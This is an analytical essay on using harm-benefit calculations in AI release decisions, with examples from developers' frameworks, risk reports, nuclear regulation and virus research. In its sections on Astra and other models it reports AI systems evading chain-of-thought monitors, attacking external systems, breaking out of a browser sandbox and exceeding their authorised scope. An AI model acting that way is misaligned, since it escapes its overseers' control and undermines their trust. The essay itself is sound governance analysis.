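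Suppose the developer counts lost benefit as the cost of reducing risk. Moving from public to trusted access costs 12 and removes 10.5 of expected harm, or $1.14 for each dollar of harm avoided. That cost is hardly disproportionate to the harm avoided, so the developer should move to trusted access. Withholding the model would cost another 8 and remove the last 1.5, or $5.33 per dollar. Critics call ALARP vague, and here the decision depends on how high a cost per dollar of harm avoided counts as disproportionate. With a limit of $3 the developer stops at trusted access, with a limit of $10 it withholds the model, and with a limit of $1 it chooses the option with the highest net value.

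| Rule | Choice | Public access would win if its chance of a disaster were below |
|---|---|---|
| Highest net value | Public access | 2.3% |
| Expected harm of at most 5 | Trusted access | 0.6% |
| At most a 1% chance of losing more than 100 | Trusted access | 1% |
| ALARP, with a limit of $3 per dollar | Trusted access | 0.7% |

The net-value choice would change if the chance of a disaster were 2.3% instead of 2%, a smaller difference than anyone could detect. Trusted access lowers expected net value by 1.5 a year, but it also reduces the chance of at least one disaster in ten years from 18% to 1%. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but a developer that looks only at net value would reject it.

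Caps have their own faults. A cap on harm ignores the size of the benefit, so the developer would have to reject public access even if the benefit were 2,000 instead of 20. A cap on the chance of extreme harm also treats a loss of $101 billion and a loss of $10 trillion alike. Dutch nuclear regulators address the second problem by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely.

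Choosing the cap is also hard. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries, and the caps differ enormously. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly chance of 1 in a million as acceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels require 1 in 100 billion. Shipping regulators used a more systematic method. They calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI because revenue is a poor guide to AI's benefit.

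A developer should keep its harm estimate some way below the cap, whatever the cap is. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a safety margin to cover weak testing, safeguards that people bypass and abilities that improve after the assessment. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out. If the developer in the example allowed for its harm estimate being three times too low, trusted access would only just pass, at 4.5 against a cap of 5.

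A reasonable compromise is to use caps to reject the worst options, choose the option with the highest net value from the rest, and then look for cheap ways to reduce its remaining risk.

### Should harm estimates decide releases directly?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Companies would then base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds rather than directly on risk estimates, at least until the estimates become more reliable.

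Suppose a company will accept up to $1 billion a year of added harm. According to its harm model, an AI model that solves 30% of the tasks in a hacking test would add $0.4 billion, one that solves 50% would add $1 billion, and one that solves 70% would add $3 billion. The company sets its capability threshold at 50% and requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores higher. When it finishes a new model, its testers only need to compare the score with 50%, without debating harm-model inputs such as the number of criminals in the week of the launch.

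A test score is also much less uncertain than an estimate of harm.

The case for using harm estimates directly is that a test score can't show which form of access is acceptable, and that capability thresholds go out of date. If the number of criminals able to use such a model doubles, a score of 50% then corresponds to $2 billion of harm, but the threshold doesn't change. Koessler and colleagues accept that capability thresholds go out of date, and suggest comparing harm estimates directly with a risk threshold as a further check.

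Capability tests can be noisy too. Anterola and colleagues, who follow Koessler's advice, propose requiring developers to strengthen their safeguards once an AI model can complete the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. They would keep this trigger even if their dollar estimates changed, because no model managed the attack before 2026. To prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they use, a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in ten runs.

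Still, that is a small problem compared with the uncertainty in some harm estimates. The top of Righetti's range for deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism was about 250 times the bottom. If a cap fell inside that range, the release decision would depend on which estimate was used.

Basing the decision directly on the estimate therefore seems justified when its whole plausible range is above or below the cap, as it was for the added cybercrime from public access to Mythos Preview. When the cap falls inside the range, the estimate can still trigger further scrutiny. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or pay for more thorough outside testing.

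### Many releases under one cap

A cap on the harm from each release doesn't limit the total. If ten developers each make a release that adds $0.9 billion of harm under a cap of $1 billion, the total is $9 billion, even though every developer has kept to the rule. A single developer could add the same amount with ten releases.

The $9 billion total is correct only if each figure is the harm a release adds beyond all earlier ones. If attackers need only one of ten interchangeable AI models, and each developer measures harm against a world with none of them, the true total may be little more than $0.9 billion. Developers make the opposite error, as in the earlier case of five companies, when each assumes the others' models will be available anyway and reports almost no added harm. To limit the total, a regulator would have to set one baseline for everyone, such as the AI models available on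 a certain date, and count the harm from all later releases toward a shared limit.

American space regulators similarly combined their limits on the different dangers of a single rocket launch. They used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, which allowed a total of 90 in a million. In 2016 they switched to one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed barely changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it cut the risk from blast.

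Harms are harder to add up for AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to combine economic losses, deaths and rights violations, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an otherwise safe model.

Someone would also have to divide the budget among the developers. With equal shares of a $1 billion budget, each of the ten developers could add only $0.1 billion of harm, which might block a very useful release. Allocating the budget first come, first served would reward developers for rushing. Prioritizing releases with the most benefit per dollar of harm would do the most good in principle, but it relies on benefit estimates, which are weaker than the harm estimates.

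No regulator has the power to run such a budget yet. Anterola and colleagues think outsiders could already at least partly check compliance with a shared minimum standard for cyber capability, but that nobody could enforce it. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for missing a standard shared with other companies.

### The unilateralist's curse

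Developers can also disagree about whether a release would do more harm than good. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that this leads to too many harmful actions even when everyone wants only the common good.

Suppose five developers could each publish the weights of an equally capable AI model, and one publication is enough to give everyone the capability. The true value of publishing is −1. Each developer's estimate differs from the truth by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer will wrongly think publication worthwhile if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is

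1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.58

The chance of publication is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. Commercial pressure also increases this risk. If the prospect of revenue leads each of the five to publish whenever its estimate is above −0.5, the chance rises to 84%.

The next table compares some remedies under the same assumptions. It also shows their results when publication would be beneficial, with a true value of +1.

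| How the five developers decide | Chance of publication if it is harmful (−1) | Chance of publication if it is beneficial (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Each publishes only if its own estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| They take a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They share their estimates and follow the average | 1% | 99% |
| All five have to agree | 0.01% | 42% |

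In theory, sharing estimates works best, but developers may have to reveal dangerous details to explain their estimates, and people often still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

A developer can raise its own bar for release without talking to anyone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best bar is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four, if the true values of possible releases vary about as much as the errors in estimating them. To use this result, a developer has to know roughly how many others could publish and how unreliable their judgements are.

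A vote works only if the losers accept the result, and someone has to decide who votes. If only companies that can build such a model vote, companies that held back because they thought it too dangerous have no say, and neither do the people it might harm. Deferring to national law avoids a vote, but then the most permissive country decides for the rest. Voluntary restraint has worked at least once. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference in 1975 settled on safety guidelines.

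Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, because a single pessimist can block a good release. Under this rule, the five developers would block a beneficial publication 58% of the time.

All these figures hold only if the developers' errors are independent. If the developers rely on the same few experts, their errors will be similar, which weakens the curse but also makes a vote less useful. In the extreme case where all five make the same error, the chance of a harmful publication is 16% whether they vote or not. *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection. If most people take their opinion from one guru, the majority view is effectively a single opinion, and the few who disagree with it may have better evidence.

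Another LessWrong essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse isn't inherent in collective action, because developers that understood the problem would allow for it by raising their threshold for release. In practice, people usually don't allow for it enough. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, elected policymakers, doctors and judges. Participants often went ahead when an action looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which made them more careful when only a few people could act and knew the stakes were high. The leading AI developers are in a fairly similar position, so the curse may be milder for them than the 58% suggests, at least before accounting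 for commercial pressure.

The curse matters most for open weights, since nobody can recall them.

Some people object that much progress has come from individuals who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues would presumably have withheld. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the unilateralist's curse was a useful counterweight. Neither reply proves that restraint is right for AI releases, but a developer that finds itself alone in wanting to publish has good reason to check its estimate again.

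### Who should own, challenge and update the model

A company that wants its harm estimate to fall below a cap needs only small changes to the inputs. Suppose an attack has five stages and the honest estimate of harm is $2.5 billion a year. Lowering the probability of each stage by a fifth cuts the estimate to $0.82 billion, below a cap of $1 billion, and a reviewer might accept each of the five changes.

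Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor estimate each stage. Someone who estimates only the chance of obtaining a virus doesn't know what answer would allow the release. The assessors still need to work from the same detailed scenario, and whoever combines their estimates can influence the result by choosing which attacks to include.

Dividing the work therefore seems best. A named person on the safety team, whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, should be responsible for the harm model and its inputs. The product team can supply the benefit estimate, since it knows the customers, but the safety team should check it for common errors, such as counting revenue as social benefit. Someone outside the company should challenge both estimates, with enough access to build a separate calculation rather than only comment on the company's. That person will also need measurements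 that only the company can provide, such as how often fake customers pass identity checks and how often users get around the filters.

Regulators have information that companies lack, including intelligence about how many people are trying to carry out attacks. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the cap, since the public bears the harm while the company collects the revenue. Until regulators set it, the company's board could approve the cap before testing starts, and senior managers could decide on each release within it.

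One veto, held by someone who has seen all the reviewers' reasons, would probably work better than giving every reviewer a veto, which has the same problem as requiring unanimity among developers. If five reviewers with vetoes each made independent errors of the size in the earlier example, they would block more than half of the releases that were worth +1.

The owner also has to update the harm-benefit model after the release. A new safeguard, a way around an old one, a serious incident, a rival's release or an unexpected test score could change the answer. Ziosi and colleagues note that standard risk management requires a new assessment after every new safeguard, and that a developer should stop or withdraw a release if the risk is still too high. The owner should keep old versions of the harm-benefit model so that reviewers can see whether an input changed because of new evidence or because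 the launch date was near.

A company should start the same process before its own staff begin using a new AI model. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know much less about how companies make decisions about internal use, and cite researchers who suspect that many companies have no formal process for them.

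## What AI developers record about weighing harm and benefit

The leading AI companies publish long documents about the dangers of their models, but they rarely quantify expected harm, and even more rarely expected benefit. Outsiders can't tell from these documents what the companies calculate in private. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages to decide which threats to prioritise, and at other times reasons informally, but it didn't publish the estimates.

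### Forecasting the launch of GPT-4

OpenAI was worried that launching GPT-4 would push competitors to move faster and neglect safety. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the company recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect measurable signs of such a race. The forecasters predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce the acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

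OpenAI released GPT-4 that March and didn't explain in the system card whether the forecasts had changed its plans. It said that quiet publicity has limited effect when a model has new abilities that anyone can try, and it called its forecasting approach experimental. It published no probabilities and no estimate of what users would lose by waiting six months. The forecasters supplied only part of a comparison, because they covered one harm and none of the benefits.

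### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for each threat and then overall, and explain whether it thinks the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and any release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

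The procedure is stricter when Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because other companies would create much of that risk anyway, it has to compare its models and safeguards with theirs, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust also have to approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company's own contribution is small. This partly addresses the problem of five companies each reporting a marginal risk near zero.

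Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to compare harm and benefit for each release. Risk Reports follow a schedule, and when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of the risks but not of the benefits. In the Risk Reports, Anthropic also judges its activities as a whole. If its other activities did $10 billion of net good a year and one new release did $1 billion of net harm, the total would still be $9 billion of net good. Anthropic could truthfully report that its work was justified, even though cancelling the release would do more good.

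### What the Risk Reports contain

Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports, on its page about the policy, as documents that "quantify risk", but February's summary gives the ratings in words. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI and from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

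Phrases like "very low" are hard to use in a calculation. One reader might take "very low" to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance per year and another 1 in a million. For a disaster costing $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year on the first reading and $10 million on the second.

Most of the numbers in the February report measure what the AI models can do. In one trial, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. That is about 2.5 times as high, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from results like this how much the model would help a real attacker over several months. It cites Righetti's bioterrorism study as preliminary evidence that AI could make attacks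 materially more likely, but doesn't use his figures to make an estimate for its own models.

Anthropic lists activities it counts as benefits, including discounts of 70% to 75% for nonprofits, research connectors that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety research, and advice to policymakers. The company tries to include only what it contributes beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right baseline, but it doesn't add the contributions up. It concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but concedes that it may be speeding up competitors with weaker safeguards, an effect it finds hard to quantify.

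Anthropic argues that the risks are low, so the benefits don't need much defence yet. It expects the benefits section to matter more if the risks rise. The argument is reasonable if "low" means low expected harm, but a small chance of an enormous disaster can still outweigh the benefits of many useful activities.

The February report discusses one trade-off directly. Anthropic could extend its biological filters to everything that might help someone design a novel weapon, but that could block valuable medical research. The company wasn't sure that any way of making this risk very low would do enough good to outweigh the harm to society. It handles the conflict in its existing filters by exempting vetted customers, including a life sciences company that can use up to 10,000 exemptions.

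### More numbers in August

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the danger that AI systems pursue aims their developers would reject, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

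The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the August document in detail. Anthropic defines misalignment risk there as expected harm, and splits it into parts:

risk = Σ (probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm not prevented)

Anthropic's formula adds together terms for misalignment that the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic then argues about the size of these terms in words such as "very unlikely". thezvi accepts the formula as true by definition but doesn't know how anyone would measure the terms.

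Even without numbers, the formula helps people see where they disagree. For example, Anthropic thinks it somewhat likely that someone would prevent catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment. thezvi disagrees, arguing that people would be unlikely to stop a problem nobody had noticed.

Anthropic did publish probabilities for novel weapons. It considered well-resourced groups that might develop something much worse than Covid-19. The first three rows and the last row of the table show Anthropic's figures, as thezvi reports them.

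| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given group makes an attempt | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt produces such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| Chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases it | 5% | 20% |
| Product for one group | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Chance of a catastrophe per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The low and high ends of the last row are each ten times the product, so the estimate seems to be based on about ten such groups. With 30 groups, the high end would be about 1 in 17.

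These figures are enough for a rough expected-harm calculation. Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19, and its February report quotes an estimate that the pandemic cost $13.8 trillion in lost output. Ten times that is $138 trillion, so the expected loss ranges 400-fold, from about $0.7 billion to $276 billion a year, before counting any deaths. This range covers the harm from the catastrophe itself. To find the harm from releasing an AI model, Anthropic would have to estimate how much the model raises each probability.

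thezvi thinks even the high end is too low. Large states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and the chance of accidental release looks small given the history of laboratory accidents. He also finds it odd that the Risk Reports leave cyberattacks out of their main threats. That omission matters here, since cybercrime is the area where published harm models are most developed.

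Anthropic again listed activities it counts as benefits, such as Project Glasswing and its support for safety laws, and again concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test. thezvi sees some merit in the list but points out that the company can't be objective about it.

The August report also disclosed that Anthropic was keeping an AI model for internal use. It called this Model 2 and described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi thinks there could be several good reasons for not releasing the model. It might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous, or its release might speed up competitors. A comparison of release options would show how much each reason counted.

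### How outsiders judged the reports

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy and ended with a more positive one. They were most concerned that Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable, which makes the company more likely to release a model whose risks are too high. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it should be honest about that. They also found that no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their main remaining criticism is that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact.

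Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers an AI model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can ask for a review at other times, but according to thezvi it didn't for the August report.

Anthropic gave METR unpublished material so that it could review the February report's section on automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its "very low" rating, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. A release decision shouldn't rely on an unsupported rating, even one that may be correct. METR (2026) also wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and advises people to read the original.

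A later disclosure casts doubt on another February rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats went unfiltered for eleven months. Anthropic introduced the filters in May 2025, so they were almost certainly off for this traffic when the company rated the risk from known weapons as very low, partly because of those filters. thezvi puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000 and traces the mistake to a label that marked the traffic as internal. Contractors paid to rate a chatbot's answers are unlikely to be terrorists, so the added harm was probably small. The bigger concern is that there may be other gaps in filtering, which a harm model would miss if it assumed the filters were always on.

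The policy also keeps changing. Anthropic put five versions into force between February and July 2026. The 26 May version revised the threshold for novel weapons, two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said the revision was meant to track the threat better. thezvi worries that the new wording covers only one route to such a weapon, in which AI replaces scarce human experts. He no longer takes developers' thresholds literally. He expects companies to work around a threshold when the model that crossed it seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even when no model has crossed a threshold. If he is right, the written rules are an imperfect guide to how these companies decide.

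### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines severe harm in its April 2025 version as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets no numerical limit on the probability of such harm and doesn't require anyone to estimate a model's benefit. Before OpenAI releases a model with a High or Critical capability, its Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leaders make the decision.

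OpenAI's framework also has a marginal risk clause, under which the company may lower its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

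The last condition could still permit a large change. If the rival's model answered half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's answered 2%, OpenAI could let its figure rise to 40% and remain the more protective company. The limit on overall risk might not prevent this, because attackers could already be using the rival's model. In the same situation, Anthropic's policy requires a written account of the benefits and approval from more people. Neither company says how much extra harm would be too much.

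Google DeepMind, which also takes rivals' models into account, doesn't say either. Its misuse thresholds refer to expected harm but give no number, so two of its reviewers could both follow the rules and still produce estimates of that harm that differ tenfold.

### Two decisions about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the first of its Astra models had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this possibility and the attack on Hugging Face by the company's own agents as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

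By 1 September OpenAI had decided that GPT-6 Astra did meet the threshold. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known security flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In a separate test led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

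The evidence for releasing Astra was about its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released Astra two days later but initially limited its advanced cyber functions to what Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes as a small group of testers.

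A refusal rate could be an input to a harm model, but multiplying potential harm by the share of requests that get through wouldn't give the expected harm. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI's filters and account monitoring should lower that figure, and an attack that needs many answers in a row would succeed less often. To estimate the expected harm, OpenAI would still need to know how many attackers there are, how long they persist and how much damage they do.

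OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI doesn't explain how much weight it gave to each result. Suppose Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol, but the monitors catch only a third as large a share of its misbehaviour. If they caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour and 30% of Astra's, Astra's undetected misbehaviour would be 3.5 times Sol's. If they caught 30% of Sol's and 10% of Astra's, Astra's would be about a third lower than Sol's.

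Neither OpenAI document includes a figure for expected harm or expected benefit. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work, and would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It chose a filtered public version with stronger access for a few testers. A net-value calculation could well support that choice, but OpenAI justified it by the quality of the safeguards.

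OpenAI was shelving the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on communication. This judgement was about behaviour in internal tests, and no estimate of harm or benefit seems to have accompanied it.

A benefit estimate might have supported the decision, because customers already had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement between the two versions. But a bar on behaviour leads to the same decision however much that improvement is worth.

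### What the law requires developers to justify

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to justify releasing a model. They must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words, and explain in a report to regulators why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also describe the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They don't have to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

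California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Their safety frameworks must also describe how they use such assessments in deciding whether to release. The law doesn't set a level of risk above which release is forbidden. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

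In a June proposal for federal law, Anthropic (2026) suggested that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, as its own policy already requires. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that the EU code and SB 53's quarterly summaries already call for. But companies send the EU and SB 53 documents to officials and don't have to publish them in full, so regulators may have seen estimates that the public hasn't.

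## Whether quantitative models have improved decisions in other fields

No published study seems to compare AI companies' release decisions made with a harm-benefit model to those made without one. Such a study would be hard to run because a company makes each release decision once, and nobody can observe the result of the other choice. The evidence has to come from fields that have used these calculations for longer. In most of them, it is easier to show that a calculation changed a decision than to show that it improved the decision.

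### The reactor study that regulators disowned

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely nuclear power plants were to have a serious accident. About 50 plants were running by the time the study ended, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity, so the team could not estimate the likelihood from past accidents. Instead, the sixty team members, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew event trees and fault trees. They added data on how often pumps, valves and operators fail, and combined thousands of possible accident paths.

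The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the work by then, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. For 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident that killed at least 1,000 people at 1 in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

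The operating record was too short to confirm or refute these figures. The industry had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, but the chance of seeing none in that time would have been 5% even if the true rate were 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's figure was 300 times lower than that rate.

After a congressman complained about the study's summary, the NRC asked an outside group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They found that the study overstated the risk by giving no credit for operators who improvise in an emergency, and understated it by dealing poorly with common-cause failures, where one event disables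 several safety systems at once.

Common-cause failures can change a risk estimate a lot. Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a fire or wiring fault also disables both pumps 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high.

Lewis and colleagues weren't convinced that accidents started by fires, earthquakes or human error added as little risk as the study claimed. They also found the calculations too hard to follow for anyone to review them properly. The nuclear industry disputed part of this. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's results were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

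In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a policy statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the study's summary (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the principal basis for any regulatory decision, but they could still use them to compare designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account.

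Two months later, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, notes in a short history, also called *The Reactor Safety Study*, that the original study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Both played a part in the accident. The NRC had neglected this finding, the study's most useful, while promoting its least reliable number. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect the finding.

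The accident was also weak evidence that the study's estimate of the chance of a core melt was too low. Even if 100 reactors had been running from the study's publication until the accident, the central estimate would have implied less than a 2% chance of a core melt in that time, and the top of the study's range would have implied about 8%.

### Did reactors become safer?

The inquiries into Three Mile Island called for more risk assessment, and the NRC gradually did more. The NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) set a policy of using risk assessment wherever the methods and data were good enough, to complement rules listing the emergencies a plant has to withstand. The NRC also has safety goals, which resemble risk thresholds. It used them to help decide whether to impose new requirements on plants in general, but not whether to license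 a particular plant. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, using risk estimates to help set rules, then making individual decisions by those rules.

One of those rules covers station blackout, when a plant loses both its normal power supply and its emergency generators. It was the first rule for which NRC staff checked whether the results matched expectations. In that evaluation, Raughley compared expected and actual results for emergency generator reliability, risk reduction, costs and the plants' ability to cope without power. In 2000 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety reported that the rule had reduced the average frequency of core damage by about the 0.000026 per reactor per year that the NRC intended.

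Across 100 reactors, that reduction would prevent one accident every 385 years, so nobody could confirm it by counting accidents. The core damage figure comes from the same kind of model that regulators used to justify the rule. Generator reliability is a better check, because engineers can count how often the generators start.

In a June 2001 industry paper, Gaertner and True reported that the average calculated frequency of core damage had fallen almost threefold between 1992 and 2000, after every plant had studied its own weaknesses. Risk assessments had shown, for example, that the seals on some pumps could leak if the power failed, so some plants added a way to protect the seals that didn't need the plant's own power. Gaertner and True also reported a tenfold fall in significant safety events, which regulators could count.

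Markley (2001), in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*, passed this on to the NRC's advisers with some caution, noting that the paper seemed to promote the idea of a direct link between better performance and the use of risk information. Plants were also gaining experience and following new rules in those years, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Thaggard, in *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, a later NRC presentation, says only that the gains "could be attributed" to such rules and to greater use of risk-informed decisions. Of the 51 safety measures he considered, 32 showed no trend.

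The calculated gains also depend on the inputs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, objected in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* that the plants' assessments assumed workers would make far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

Engineers can point to weaknesses that risk assessment exposed and to the repairs that followed. This makes the case for using it to find faults fairly strong, but the case for using its estimate of total risk is much weaker.

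### Weighing both sides of dangerous virus research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example to learn how natural strains might evolve. An experiment could help someone design a vaccine, but it could also start an epidemic. Decisions about this research are therefore the closest precedent for decisions about releasing an AI model with both good and harmful uses.

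In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health then paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the research's risks and benefits. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes an eight-month study in three parts. For accidents, Gryphon modelled the probability and consequences of events that could lead to an outbreak. For theft and deliberate misuse, it called its analysis only "semi-quantitative". It assessed the benefits separately and by different methods, so the government couldn't subtract one result from the other to get a net value.

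The risk results were also relative, because Gryphon measured how much riskier it was to work with a modified virus than with an ordinary one. Suppose work on the modified virus has ten times the expected harm. Switching to it would add 45 expected deaths a year if work on the ordinary virus causes 5, but 45,000 if it causes 5,000. A ratio is enough to rank experiments by how much they raise the risk, but a government needs the absolute figure to judge whether the benefits justify an experiment.

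The choice of comparison could matter as much for research on modified viruses as it does for AI. In February 2016, Casagrande discussed with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, whether to use the 1918 pandemic influenza strain as the comparator. If a modified virus is ten times as risky as seasonal influenza but half as risky as the 1918 strain, which some laboratories already study, an experiment on it could look alarming compared with seasonal influenza but unremarkable compared with the 1918 strain.

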